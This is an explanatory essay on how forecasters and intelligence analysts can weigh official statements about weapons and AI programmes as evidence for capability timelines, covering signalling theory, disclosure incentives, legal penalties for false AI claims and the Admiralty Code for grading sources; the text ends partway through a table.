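# Official statements about weapons and AI programmes as evidence for capability timelines

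## What is an official capability statement, and how can it bear on a timeline?

An official capability statement is a public claim by a government or an AI developer, or by someone who speaks with its authority, about what its weapons or models can do, what they will be able to do by some date, or what a rival has or is about to have. Intelligence analysts, arms-control researchers and forecasters use such statements to estimate when a capability arrived or will arrive. They can express the estimate as a capability timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined capability exists, for example a 10 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2031 and 80 percent by 2036. A statement bears on the timeline if hearing it should change those percentages.

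An official statement is hard to place on a timeline unless the milestone it reports is defined. If a defence minister tells parliament that the country "has mastered" a new long-range missile, the sentence could refer to any of the five milestone stages between having an idea for a capability and soldiers having it ready to use.

| Milestone stage | What the minister could mean | Years until missile units have it |
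| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | Engineers have a finished design and know how to build it | 8 |
| Shown once | One missile flew, and most of it worked | 5 |
| Working reliably | Test after test succeeds | 3 |
| Produced in number | A factory is turning the missile out | 1 |
| In use | Units have the missile and can fire it | 0 |

If the minister meant that the design was finished but a listener takes the statement to mean "in use", the listener's estimate will be off by eight years, even though the minister did not lie.

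Most of the figures in the table are invented, but the five years between a first flight test and likely deployment come from earlier US intelligence estimates. Cirincione (2000), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, cited them to a Senate subcommittee. India's Agni missile took longer. One version flew in February 1994 and a longer-range one in April 1999. The Indian government declared that it meant to deploy the missile, but production had not begun when Cirincione testified in February 2000.

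The US Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) dated a missile threat from the first flight test, where earlier estimates had used the first deployment. The agencies reasoned that a country with one or two missiles, and perhaps a single test, can already threaten a city and may never "deploy" in the Cold War sense. They acknowledged that the change made threats appear a few years earlier. Cirincione counted it among three changes of yardstick that accounted for almost all of the difference from earlier estimates, and he warned that readers would see a technical leap in programmes that had advanced only slowly. The first test is a sensible stage to use for estimating when a country can make a credible threat, but a poor one for estimating when it has a missile that works. A forecaster needs to choose the stage before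 seeing the statement, because otherwise almost any statement can be made to fit.

### Whose programme, and what kind of claim

A minister who talks about the country's own missile has access to the facts but also an interest in how they are presented. Even an admission of weakness can make a programme look stronger than it is. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its V4 model, it acknowledged that Chinese open models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. The research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months.

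A government that describes a rival's programme still has a stake in what it says, but it lacks most of the access it has to its own programme. US intelligence agencies wrote in 1999 that they had not known North Korea's Taepo Dong-1 rocket had a third stage until the day it flew in August 1998. A government's claim about a rival is therefore an estimate, and is no more reliable than the intelligence behind it.

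The form of the claim matters too, because different forms say different things about a date.

A *reached result*, if true, shows that one stage was reached on or before the day of the announcement. In April 2006 Iran announced, truthfully, that it had enriched uranium in a cascade, a linked set of the fast-spinning centrifuges that separate uranium isotopes. But David Albright, who led the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, told PBS that the Iranians were just starting to learn how to operate a very small cascade. According to a calculation cited by the Arms Control Association, one cascade of 164 machines would have to run for more than a dozen years to yield enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The announcement therefore dated the "shown once" stage quite precisely but did not establish when Iran would have a bomb.

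A stated *quantity in service* points to a later stage, and outsiders can sometimes check the number by counting. A count helps date production but is much weaker evidence of performance. In 2010, when thousands of Iranian centrifuges had long been installed, Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists estimated their efficiency at 20 percent. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010) used inspectors' data in *What is Iran’s competence in operating centrifuges?* and got a figure two to three times as high.

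A *promised date* states a plan, though it looks like the most useful form of statement because forecasters want dates. Iran promised 3,000 centrifuges by March 2007. In April 2006 the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) checked the promise against known output and calculated that, with 700 machines on hand in January and 100 more each month, Iran would not reach 3,000 until November 2007. Albright and Shire reported in *A Witches’ Brew?* that Iran had close to 3,000 installed in November 2007. The estimate, based on a rough production rate, was eight months closer than the official date, though partly by luck, since only slightly more than 300 machines had been running a year earlier and most of the growth came in a late rush.

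A *denial*, if true, shows only that something had not happened by the date of the statement, so it becomes weaker evidence as time passes. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick used this case in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* to show that even an analyst who trusted the speakers should give such an assurance less weight each month, because governments can change their minds.

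*Deliberate ambiguity* is a policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability, as Israel does with nuclear weapons. If officials use the same words before and after the capability arrives, their statements don't help date it, and only a change in wording could.

The last form, *silence*, is the hardest to interpret. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Albright (2007) considered whether Iran had mastered the centrifuge. Iran had no duty to tell International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, and did not. The inspectors' records showed that Iran's two test cascades had each enriched uranium for only about 20 of 106 days. Albright listed four possible explanations: a technical fault, a deliberate slowdown to avoid alarming other governments, a competence that Iran already had and was hiding, or simply Iran's own timetable. Iran's silence was consistent with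 both a fault, which would mean it had yet to master the centrifuge, and a hidden competence, which would mean it already had.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) advises analysts who don't see something they would expect to see to ask whether it has not happened, whether it is normally invisible, whether someone is concealing it, or whether nobody has looked. Several years of silence is decent evidence that no long-range missile test has taken place, because a missile has to fly where radars can track it, but it is weak evidence about an underground centrifuge hall.

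### What a statement does to the odds

Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fever. In his worked example, he considers whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. He gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight, because Saddam might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and then do nothing. He does count more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad, since they are more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not.

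The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as the probability of the statement if the capability exists, divided by its probability if the capability does not exist. For example, the minister might have an 80 percent chance of giving the speech if the missile works reliably and a 40 percent chance if it does not. The ratio would then be two, and the speech would raise even odds that the missile works reliably to two to one.

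The ratio does not depend on whether the statement is true, so a false statement can be informative. In April 2007 Iran announced "industrial-scale" enrichment. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that Western experts thought Iran had no more than 1,000 centrifuges, running part of the time, and considered it highly unlikely that it had moved much beyond its old pace of 100 new machines a month. They were right to doubt the claim. Albright, Shire and Brannan (2007), in *IAEA Safeguards Report on Iran*, found in late May that Iran was not yet reliably operating an enrichment plant. But they also reported that eight cascades were operating at the underground plant on 13 May. In mid-February Iran had told inspectors of two cascades there and two more nearly finished. Even if all four were complete by then, Iran had since added more than 200 machines a month. Someone who doubted the claim but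 still took it as a sign that Iran was installing centrifuges quickly would have been more accurate than someone who ignored it.

True statements can be worthless in the same way. In February 2006 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that his country could build 50,000 centrifuges. He said it a day after the agency's board had met to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to *Iran*, from the broadcaster RFE/RL. Perhaps Iran could, given enough years. But an Iranian diplomat had a strong reason to say so that week whatever state the programme was in, so the statement does little to show whether Iran was two years from the goal or twenty. The word "could" is also a poor guide to dates, because, as Cirincione observed, some people take it to mean "remotely possible" and others "will".

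A statement is harder to use as evidence when it is meant to change the outcome. Several times in 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who applied the likelihood ratio mechanically would count these warnings as evidence that missiles were on the way, since a president is more likely to issue them in that case. But Kennedy meant the warnings to keep the missiles out. Zlotnick suggests setting the ratio aside for the moment and asking what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it. The same caution applies whenever a government warns a rival about a weapon the rival has not yet built.

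### The lie, the mistake and the misreading

When a statement and the later record disagree, people usually suspect first that the speaker lied, and sometimes they are right. Soviet officials described their aid to Cuba as purely defensive, but photographs later confirmed missiles there that could reach targets deep in the United States. Readers can guard against lies by asking what the speaker stood to gain.

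An honest speaker can also be mistaken, especially about a rival. In the late 1950s, leading American experts seem to have been sincerely convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, the supposed "missile gap". Examining motives does little to catch this kind of error, so one has to ask what the speaker was in a position to know. People who argue about AI timelines have cited the episode. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) retold it in a warning against alarmist claims about other states' capabilities, and Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, used it against the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows down.

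Listeners can misjudge a programme's stage even when the speaker is honest and well informed. In February 2007 IAEA officials said that Iranian scientists had mastered centrifuge technology, the Los Angeles Times reported. In April Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told the same newspaper that most people believed they had not. The two claims need not conflict, because "mastery" had no settled meaning, as Albright explained between those dates. By the standard of Urenco, the European company whose early designs Iran had obtained illicitly, Iran would probably never achieve mastery. It could make the parts of its basic centrifuge and run the machine alone and in small groups, but it had not shown that it could run a full cascade continuously. Albright proposed asking about "adequate competency" instead, which inspectors can at least observe. Listeners also misread "industrial-scale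 enrichment" if they took it as a production figure. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation used it to declare political resolve, saying it meant that "there is no way back", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran may be spinning itself into a corner* (2007).

Claims about AI can be misread in the same way. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has argued that when a new model reaches a military capability such as autonomous targeting, the regime that controls it can field it "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that, on his reading of the history, more than ten general-purpose technologies took far longer to spread through economies and armed forces. They disagree partly about facts and partly, I suspect, about which stage they mean. One unit could have a new model running within weeks while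 the army as a whole needs a decade to reorganise around it, and "onto the field" can describe both.

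## Why do governments and companies reveal, exaggerate or hide what they can do?

Defence ministers often want rival governments to believe their missiles work, whether or not they do, so a minister's speech alone may not show whether a missile works. Economists have studied when a listener can still learn something from such statements. This depends mostly on how far from the truth the speaker wants the listener's beliefs to be, and on how much a false statement would harm the speaker.

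### When talk costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled it in *Strategic Information Transmission*. One side knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other side acts on the message. Crawford and Sobel found that the message can still convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but only in coarse form.

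Suppose a ministry knows what percentage of its missile launches would succeed, while a foreign analyst treats every figure from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The ministry wants the analyst to believe a figure ten points above the truth. That much exaggeration helps deter a rival, but a lot more might frighten the rival into building missile defences.

A ministry that wants its missile to seem 10 points better than it is can be credible using two vague phrases, but not exact figures. If it claimed 60 percent for a 50 percent missile, an analyst who expected this would subtract 10, and the ministry would then claim 70. Suppose instead that it says "in development" for anything below 30 percent and "operational" for anything above. The analyst guesses the middle of each range, 15 for the first phrase and 65 for the second. A ministry with a 20 percent missile wants the analyst to think 30. The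 honest phrase leads to a guess 15 points lower than the ministry wants, and the lie would lead to one 35 points higher, so the ministry is better off being honest. The dividing line is 30 because a ministry with a 30 percent missile wants the analyst to think 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

If the ministry wanted to add only five points, the analyst could still believe three different phrases. If it wanted to add 25 or more, the analyst could believe none of them and would learn nothing. Khrushchev wanted Washington to believe he had far more missiles than he did, so his claims probably fall into the second case. Vague official language is not always evasive, because a coarse phrase may be the most precise thing that a speaker with a moderate motive to exaggerate can say and still be believed.

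### When a false claim would be expensive

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for a speaker who lacked the capability. The total expense doesn't matter much. A military parade costs a lot, but it costs about as much with hollow missiles as with real ones, so its expense is weak evidence that the missiles are real.

A ministry that announces a launch in advance risks failing in public. Suppose a failure would lose it twice as much prestige as a success would gain, and cancelling would lose it none. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the missile works more than two times in three. An analyst who hears that the ministry has invited the foreign press can therefore raise their estimate of the missile's reliability before the launch, provided the ministry knows the missile's success rate.

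Political scientists have mostly applied this idea to resolve, meaning whether a government will fight, and much less to what its weapons can do. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes this gap and describes the two usual ways of making a signal costly. A government can tie its hands by committing itself in public, so that retreat is embarrassing, or sink costs by doing something expensive to reverse. Promising a delivery date ties a minister's hands a little, provided people remember the promise.

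Governments can also exaggerate what they can do by rigging a test. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states should show or hide their weapons, describes the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which the United States tried in 1983 and 1984 to hit incoming missile targets with an interceptor. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three interceptors did not get close enough. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensor to find. The interceptor hit the target, and officials reported a success. A Soviet analyst who assumed that nobody stages such a test without a fair chance of success would have been right, but would still have overestimated the system.

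### When silence is bad news

If outsiders can check a fact, the speaker can't usefully lie about it but can stay silent. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that outsiders will then take silence as a sign that the fact is unfavourable to the speaker.

Now suppose that the ministry with the same missile can let foreign observers watch a long series of launches without losing anything by it, and that it only wants to look as strong as possible. If every ministry stayed silent, the analyst would guess a success rate of 50 percent. Any ministry with a better missile than that would then invite observers. Only missiles between 0 and 50 percent would remain hidden, so the analyst would lower the guess for silent ministries to 25 percent, and ministries with missiles between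 25 and 50 percent would invite observers too. This continues until only the ministries with the worst missiles stay silent, and the analyst takes silence to mean that the missile fails.

The argument stops working if disclosure does the ministry significant harm. If showing the missile is as bad for the ministry as losing 20 points in the analyst's estimate, only ministries whose missiles have a success rate above 40 percent will show them. The analyst can then infer from silence that the success rate is between 0 and 40 percent, which is a much weaker conclusion. If the harm is equivalent to losing 50 points or more, no ministry discloses and the analyst learns nothing from silence.

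Inferring bad results from silence also fails if the analyst can't tell whether the ministry has anything to disclose. A ministry that has never run a long test series has no results from one to publish, and a ministry with bad results can pretend to be in the same position. Some governments also don't want to look strong. The Belfer Center's seminar summary *The Strategies of Technology Revelation and Their Sources* lists exaggerating one's weaknesses among the options open to a state with an advanced weapon, and gives avoiding a preventive attack as one reason to hide the weapon. The speaker, Nicholas Blanchette, used German air rearmament between the world wars as his case of secrecy and deception.

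AI benchmarks fit the argument's conditions better than missiles do. A large developer can run most public tests cheaply, and everyone knows it can. If it reports the same coding test for three models in a row and leaves it out for the fourth, a reasonable first guess is that the fourth score was disappointing. But developers also drop tests that have become too easy or turn out to contain errors.

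### Weapons that stop working once the rival knows

Revealing some weapons can make them useless. Unlike a new tank, a method of breaking into an enemy's software may stop working once the enemy learns of it, because it depends on a flaw that the enemy can repair. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, call these clandestine capabilities. Much of the earlier literature held that states have little reason to reveal them, but Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes gains by doing so. They argue that this is more likely when the state has another way of doing the same job and the rival would be slow to fix the weakness even after learning of it.

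Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which Long described on a podcast of the journal International Security (2021). In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, which gave it a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way. It kept this capability secret because it valued the warning and believed the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily. Then John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, and the Soviets developed longer-range missiles and moved their submarines to waters near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the capability and had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew what it could do. Chiefs of Naval Operations began to discuss the capability in testimony to Congress. According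 to one former policymaker, the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that they could not climb it.

An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), describes shorter cases. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. By contrast, the United States reportedly never hinted at CANOPY WING, an early-1980s electronic warfare programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The evidence for the CANOPY WING case is weaker because it comes from East German intelligence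 sources.

The submarine case is useful evidence because the same country made opposite choices about the same kind of capability, becoming more open once it believed the Soviets would be slow to respond. It is weaker evidence about uniqueness, because Long does not say that the capability had become less unique by the 1980s. Secrets that governments kept successfully are also missing from the record, so nobody can count how often a state met both conditions and stayed silent.

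Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, an exchange that includes a response by Green and Long, discussed the further danger of technological diffusion, in which a rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it. Mahnken also lists the fear of imitation among the reasons for secrecy. If this fear is strong, a state has reason to hide even a capability that meets both of Green and Long's conditions, so its silence is weaker evidence that the capability doesn't exist.

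Green and Long expect a rival not to believe a state that announces a capability without proving it. A better way around the dilemma is to show the effect and hide the mechanism. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA assessed that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat and perhaps to focus their research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. In *Article Review 145*, a generally favourable review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) similarly argues that a navy can show it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how its missile finds them.

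Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may disappoint in action because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Mahnken's example is the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The secrecy around it gave French forces little chance to learn how to use it, and it had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War. When a government reveals a weapon it has had for years, its forces may therefore still not be able to use it well.

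### Disclosure as a tool of competition

The date on which a government reveals a weapon may have little to do with when the weapon was ready. Mahnken gives the history of the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The aircraft first flew in 1981 and the Air Force declared it operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon didn't unveil it until November 1988. An analyst who assumed the aircraft was in service when Brown spoke would have been three years too early, and one who relied on the unveiling would have been five years too late.

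Electoral politics influenced the timing of both stealth announcements. Brown spoke during a presidential campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the administration's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, though the stealth programme would also soon have needed budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused its predecessor of using the secret for political gain, delayed its own announcement until just after the 1988 election.

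Mahnken uses the B-1 bomber as an example of the opposite approach. The United States developed it openly, and its planners had good reason to think that a low-flying bomber would push the Soviets to spend more on air defence, which already took about 15 percent of their military budget. An announced programme can have this effect even if the weapon never enters service. The Soviets launched two very expensive projects, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American high-altitude aircraft, most of which were never fielded.

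Mahnken wants the United States to do more of this deliberately. His suggestions include hinting at capabilities that do not exist, revealing old projects that led nowhere, and disclosing that a programme is further along than rivals had imagined. He also writes that a demonstration can make deployment look nearer than it is. These are proposals, not descriptions of current policy, but they show that a forecaster can't treat a democratic government's hints about new technology as neutral information.

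Officials within a government also disagree about what to reveal. In Mahnken's account, those who buy weapons want to show progress and protect their funding, security officials want to hide as much as possible, and the forces that will use the weapon want some disclosure and some secrecy. A sudden announcement may therefore reflect only one office's need for money that year.

Crises give governments another reason to speak. Because states hide or exaggerate their strength and the historical record is patchy, Jensen and colleagues used a formal model of two rival states to ask when revealing a secret weapon makes sense. They found three scenarios:

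- *Reveal to substitute.* A state that is much stronger than its rival realises shows the weapon in place of direct military pressure. This works only if the rival notices and recalculates the balance.
- *Reveal to reduce risk.* The two sides are about equally strong and one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders fear a loss at home. The other shows the weapon to make the gamble look worse and buy time for talks.
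- *Reveal to compensate.* A state whose forces have performed badly in another war shows new technology so that rivals do not mark down their estimate of its strength too far. The study expected Russia, after its setbacks in Ukraine, to showcase new weapons more than the United States would.

Long is more sceptical about disclosure in crises. A rival can back down, repair the newly revealed weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later, so the state has given up its secret for a short delay. Jensen and colleagues ask whether a disclosure can calm a crisis, while Long asks whether the gain will last, so their views are closer than they look. Long supports his view of peacetime disclosure with a historical case, whereas the three scenarios come from a model and still need testing against real crises.

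The third scenario, in which a government needs to repair its reputation, matters most for dating a capability. Such a government has a motive to make an announcement immediately, whatever stage its weapon has reached, and a stronger motive than usual to exaggerate. The timing of the announcement is therefore very weak evidence of how far the weapon has progressed.

### An AI developer's audiences

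AI developers usually make their claims in public, to several audiences at once, and each audience gives them different reasons to overstate or understate their capabilities. The table lists the likely incentives.

| Audience | Reason to claim more | Reason to claim less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | A nearer breakthrough supports a higher valuation | A missed target hurts the next funding round and may bring lawsuits |
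| Customers | They pay for a product that does more work | They cancel if it fails, and some avoid a product that sounds dangerous |
| Recruits | Researchers want to work at the frontier | Some will not join a company that seems reckless |
| Regulators | A powerful technology attracts state support, or rules that suit the company | A higher stated capability can bring new duties or a delayed release |
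| Rivals | An apparent lead may discourage them | Details of a new method help them to copy it |

A developer can be quite accurate about what its model does today and far too optimistic about next year, because customers care about current performance and investors care about future performance. The reasons to understate are strongest for capabilities that frighten people, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for methods that a competitor could reproduce from a good description.

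Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make cheap talk more honest. A company that would privately exaggerate its model to investors and play it down to regulators may be more honest in public, where the two temptations roughly cancel out. They also showed that a second audience can ruin the credibility a message would have had in private.

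Warnings about danger are especially hard to interpret. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse, then released it that November. The warning could make OpenAI look cautious to regulators and its model look powerful to investors. A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is therefore a statement against interest only when the developer gives something up because of it, for example by delaying a product that customers would have paid for.

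### What a false claim costs in law

Legal penalties can discourage false or exaggerated claims, but US securities law does this unevenly. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that file regular public reports from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, provided they label the statements as forecasts and attach meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery.

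The shield does not cover statements of present fact. If a company tells investors that its software completes 90 percent of orders without human help, and knows that the figure is wrong, the investors can sue for fraud, whether the shares are listed or sold privately. So a precise claim to investors about what a system does today carries some legal risk, while a vague claim about what it will do over the next three years, the period forecasters most want to know about, carries very little.

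US authorities have brought cases over exaggerated AI claims, mostly against small firms:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled with two investment advisers that had overstated their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.
- In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement under which DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", would pay $193,000.
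- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had misled investors about how far its drive-through ordering system worked without people. It imposed no fine.
- In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers did nearly all of them.

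Most of these cases depended on whether a company was using AI as it claimed, which investigators can establish from records and employees. The DoNotPay case was about performance, but the commission's complaint was that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. No case on the list tested a claim that a frontier model reasons like a scientist or will soon replace one, which would be much harder to disprove. The fines are also tiny compared with what a large developer can raise by making an impressive announcement. Criminal charges are a more serious deterrent, but prosecutors need evidence of intent.

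A prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, is a better source than a press release. The 1995 US law that shields companies' forecasts from some lawsuits does not cover a company's first public offering, and investors who sue over a material false statement in the registration papers generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A developer's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to cut claims that its engineers can't support. If the chief executive says in an interview that a system does the work of a researcher, but the prospectus says that it "may assist" researchers, the prospectus is the better guide to what the system can do now. It is less useful for predicting what will happen, because the lawyers will list even remote risks.

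California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers a narrower subject than securities law, but it applies to false denials as well as exaggeration, which is the usual issue in securities cases. It bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A company that publicly denied a dangerous capability it had measured in its own tests could therefore break this law. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold, so the law makes a company's denial only slightly stronger evidence unless the company expects several violations or fears the publicity more than the fine.

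## How do intelligence analysts grade a source and a claim?

Intelligence analysts often judge separately how far they trust a report's source in general and how likely the particular claim is to be true. Many use the Admiralty Code, which gives the source a letter and the claim a number, so a report might be graded B2. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code in the Second World War, and NATO and the US Army later used it.

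Valentina Dragos posted the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard, STANAG 2511, on a working group's forum. The letters describe source reliability.

| Letter | Label | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has been right before, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Analysts have used the source occasionally and have some confidence in it |
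| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Analysts have not used the source before |

The numbers describe information credibility. The "target" is the country or group that the analyst is watching.

| Number | Label | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
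| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The claim certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make the claim likely enough, but its source may not be independent of theirs |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is insufficient, but the claim fits the target's past behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with earlier reports or the target's usual behaviour |
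| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with the target's usual behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Analysts know nothing they could compare the claim with |

Analysts must grade the source and the claim independently, because an unreliable source sometimes passes on a true report (E1) and a very reliable source is sometimes wrong (A5).

### Grading a minister's boast

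Suppose a defence minister announces that a new missile flew 5,000 kilometres last week and has now entered service. The ministry posts a video of the speech, so an analyst can be certain who made the claim, but that doesn't make the minister a reliable source. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the US Army's version of the code, in which an A means no doubt about a source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency", and the video proves only authenticity.

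The analyst must base the ministry's reliability letter on its record, which may vary by subject. Suppose foreign radars confirmed nine of its last ten claims about test flights, but only three of its last ten announcements that a weapon had entered service were true at the time. The ministry then deserves a B on flights and a D on weapons in service. A single letter based on all twenty claims would understate its reliability on flights and overstate it on weapons in service. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Army, Samet (1975) suggested separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same source.

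NATO's definitions of the letters mention the source's record but not its motive. An analyst can still consider motive when choosing which past claims to compare. If the minister spoke just before a vote on the missile's budget, the best comparison is with claims the ministry made earlier when it needed money. If the minister had instead admitted that a launch failed, that would be a statement against interest, and the ministry's record of boasting would be a poor guide to it.

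The two claims in the announcement also need separate numbers. Nobody else has reported last week's flight, but radars tracked the same missile on a shorter flight in the spring, so the flight claim fits the known programme and gets a 3. The claim about service gets a 4, because this country has always taken about five years to go from first flight to deployment. The full grades are B3 for the flight claim and D4 for the service claim.

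Then another government publishes radar data that show a flight of 5,000 kilometres. This independent check improves the flight claim's grade from 3 to 1. If the radar had shown 1,500 kilometres, the grade would have dropped to 5. The claim about service stays at 4, because one flight doesn't show that any unit has the missile. To improve that grade, the analyst would need evidence such as satellite photographs of launchers and crews at a base. The letter grades hardly change, since one confirmed flight adds only one success to the ministry's record.

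If the minister says only that the country "has mastered" the missile, the claim is harder to grade because it isn't clear what to compare it with. It is more useful to grade each possible meaning separately than to give the whole claim a 6, which NATO's definition reserves for cases in which no other number can be used accurately. Before the radar data came out, "we have a finished design" might get a 3 and "our units have it" a 4. Afterwards, "it has flown 5,000 kilometres" gets a 1 and "our units have it" still gets a 4. The radar data can't show which of these the minister meant.

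The worst grade for a source is E, not F, and it means the source has a bad record. F means the source has no record, so a newly founded space agency starts at F, as does an AI developer that announces its first model, however impressive the people who run it. The Army's definition of F is slightly broader than NATO's because it covers any source that analysts have too little information to evaluate, which could include a source with one earlier report. In either version, a claim from an F source can be graded 1 if someone else confirms it.

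### What American analysts must write about their sources

A grade of D4 doesn't show why the analyst doubts the minister. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress demanded common standards for intelligence analysis. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe in words what affects the quality and credibility of their sources, and it contains no letter grades. The factors it lists include a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and "denial and deception", meaning efforts to hide the truth or plant a false version of it.

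For the missile, an analyst might write, "The minister sees the test results but spoke two days before a budget vote, and seven of the ministry's last ten announcements that a weapon was in service were premature." A reader learns more from this than from a grade of D, and can disagree with the reasoning.

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish what a source reported from what they assume or conclude. "The minister said that the missile is in service" is information, while "units probably have the missile" is a judgement. Words for likelihood have fixed ranges, so "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, based on the evidence and reasoning behind it, but they must do so in a separate sentence from the likelihood.

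Under a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should also cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. For a speech, that means the speech itself rather than a newspaper's account of it. The directive also requires agencies to remove the sourcing information from reports meant for the public, so a reader of a published US assessment of a rival's missile gets the conclusion without most of the information needed to grade it.

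Reviewers may also disagree about whether a report meets the standards. Researchers in Melbourne trained fifteen people with research experience in the humanities to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria from ICD 203. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor, a single reviewer's scores reached 0.37. The average of three reviewers' scores reached 0.61, which is only just good. This is a reason not to rely on one reviewer, although the study doesn't show how well professionals would do on real reports.

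### Do people keep the two grades apart?

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of the grades that soldiers gave to reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet's summary, fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the graded reports, 87 percent had a letter and a number in matching positions, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 percent were B2, so the grades did little to distinguish one report from another. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who have studied intelligence methods for Canada's defence research agency, suggest that B2 is popular because it indicates good information from a trustworthy source without making the grader look overconfident.

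Reliable sources do tend to send true reports, so matching grades don't prove that the soldiers broke the rule of independence. Samet tested the question more directly with 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task he gave them half of a grade and asked how probable each option for the other half was. Ten captains answered as if the letter were no guide to the number. The other 27 expected the two to match, with a C source most often getting a 3.

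In another task, the captains read that an intelligence report had predicted an attack on their camp. They used the report's grade to estimate how likely the attack was. These are their average answers, in percent.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
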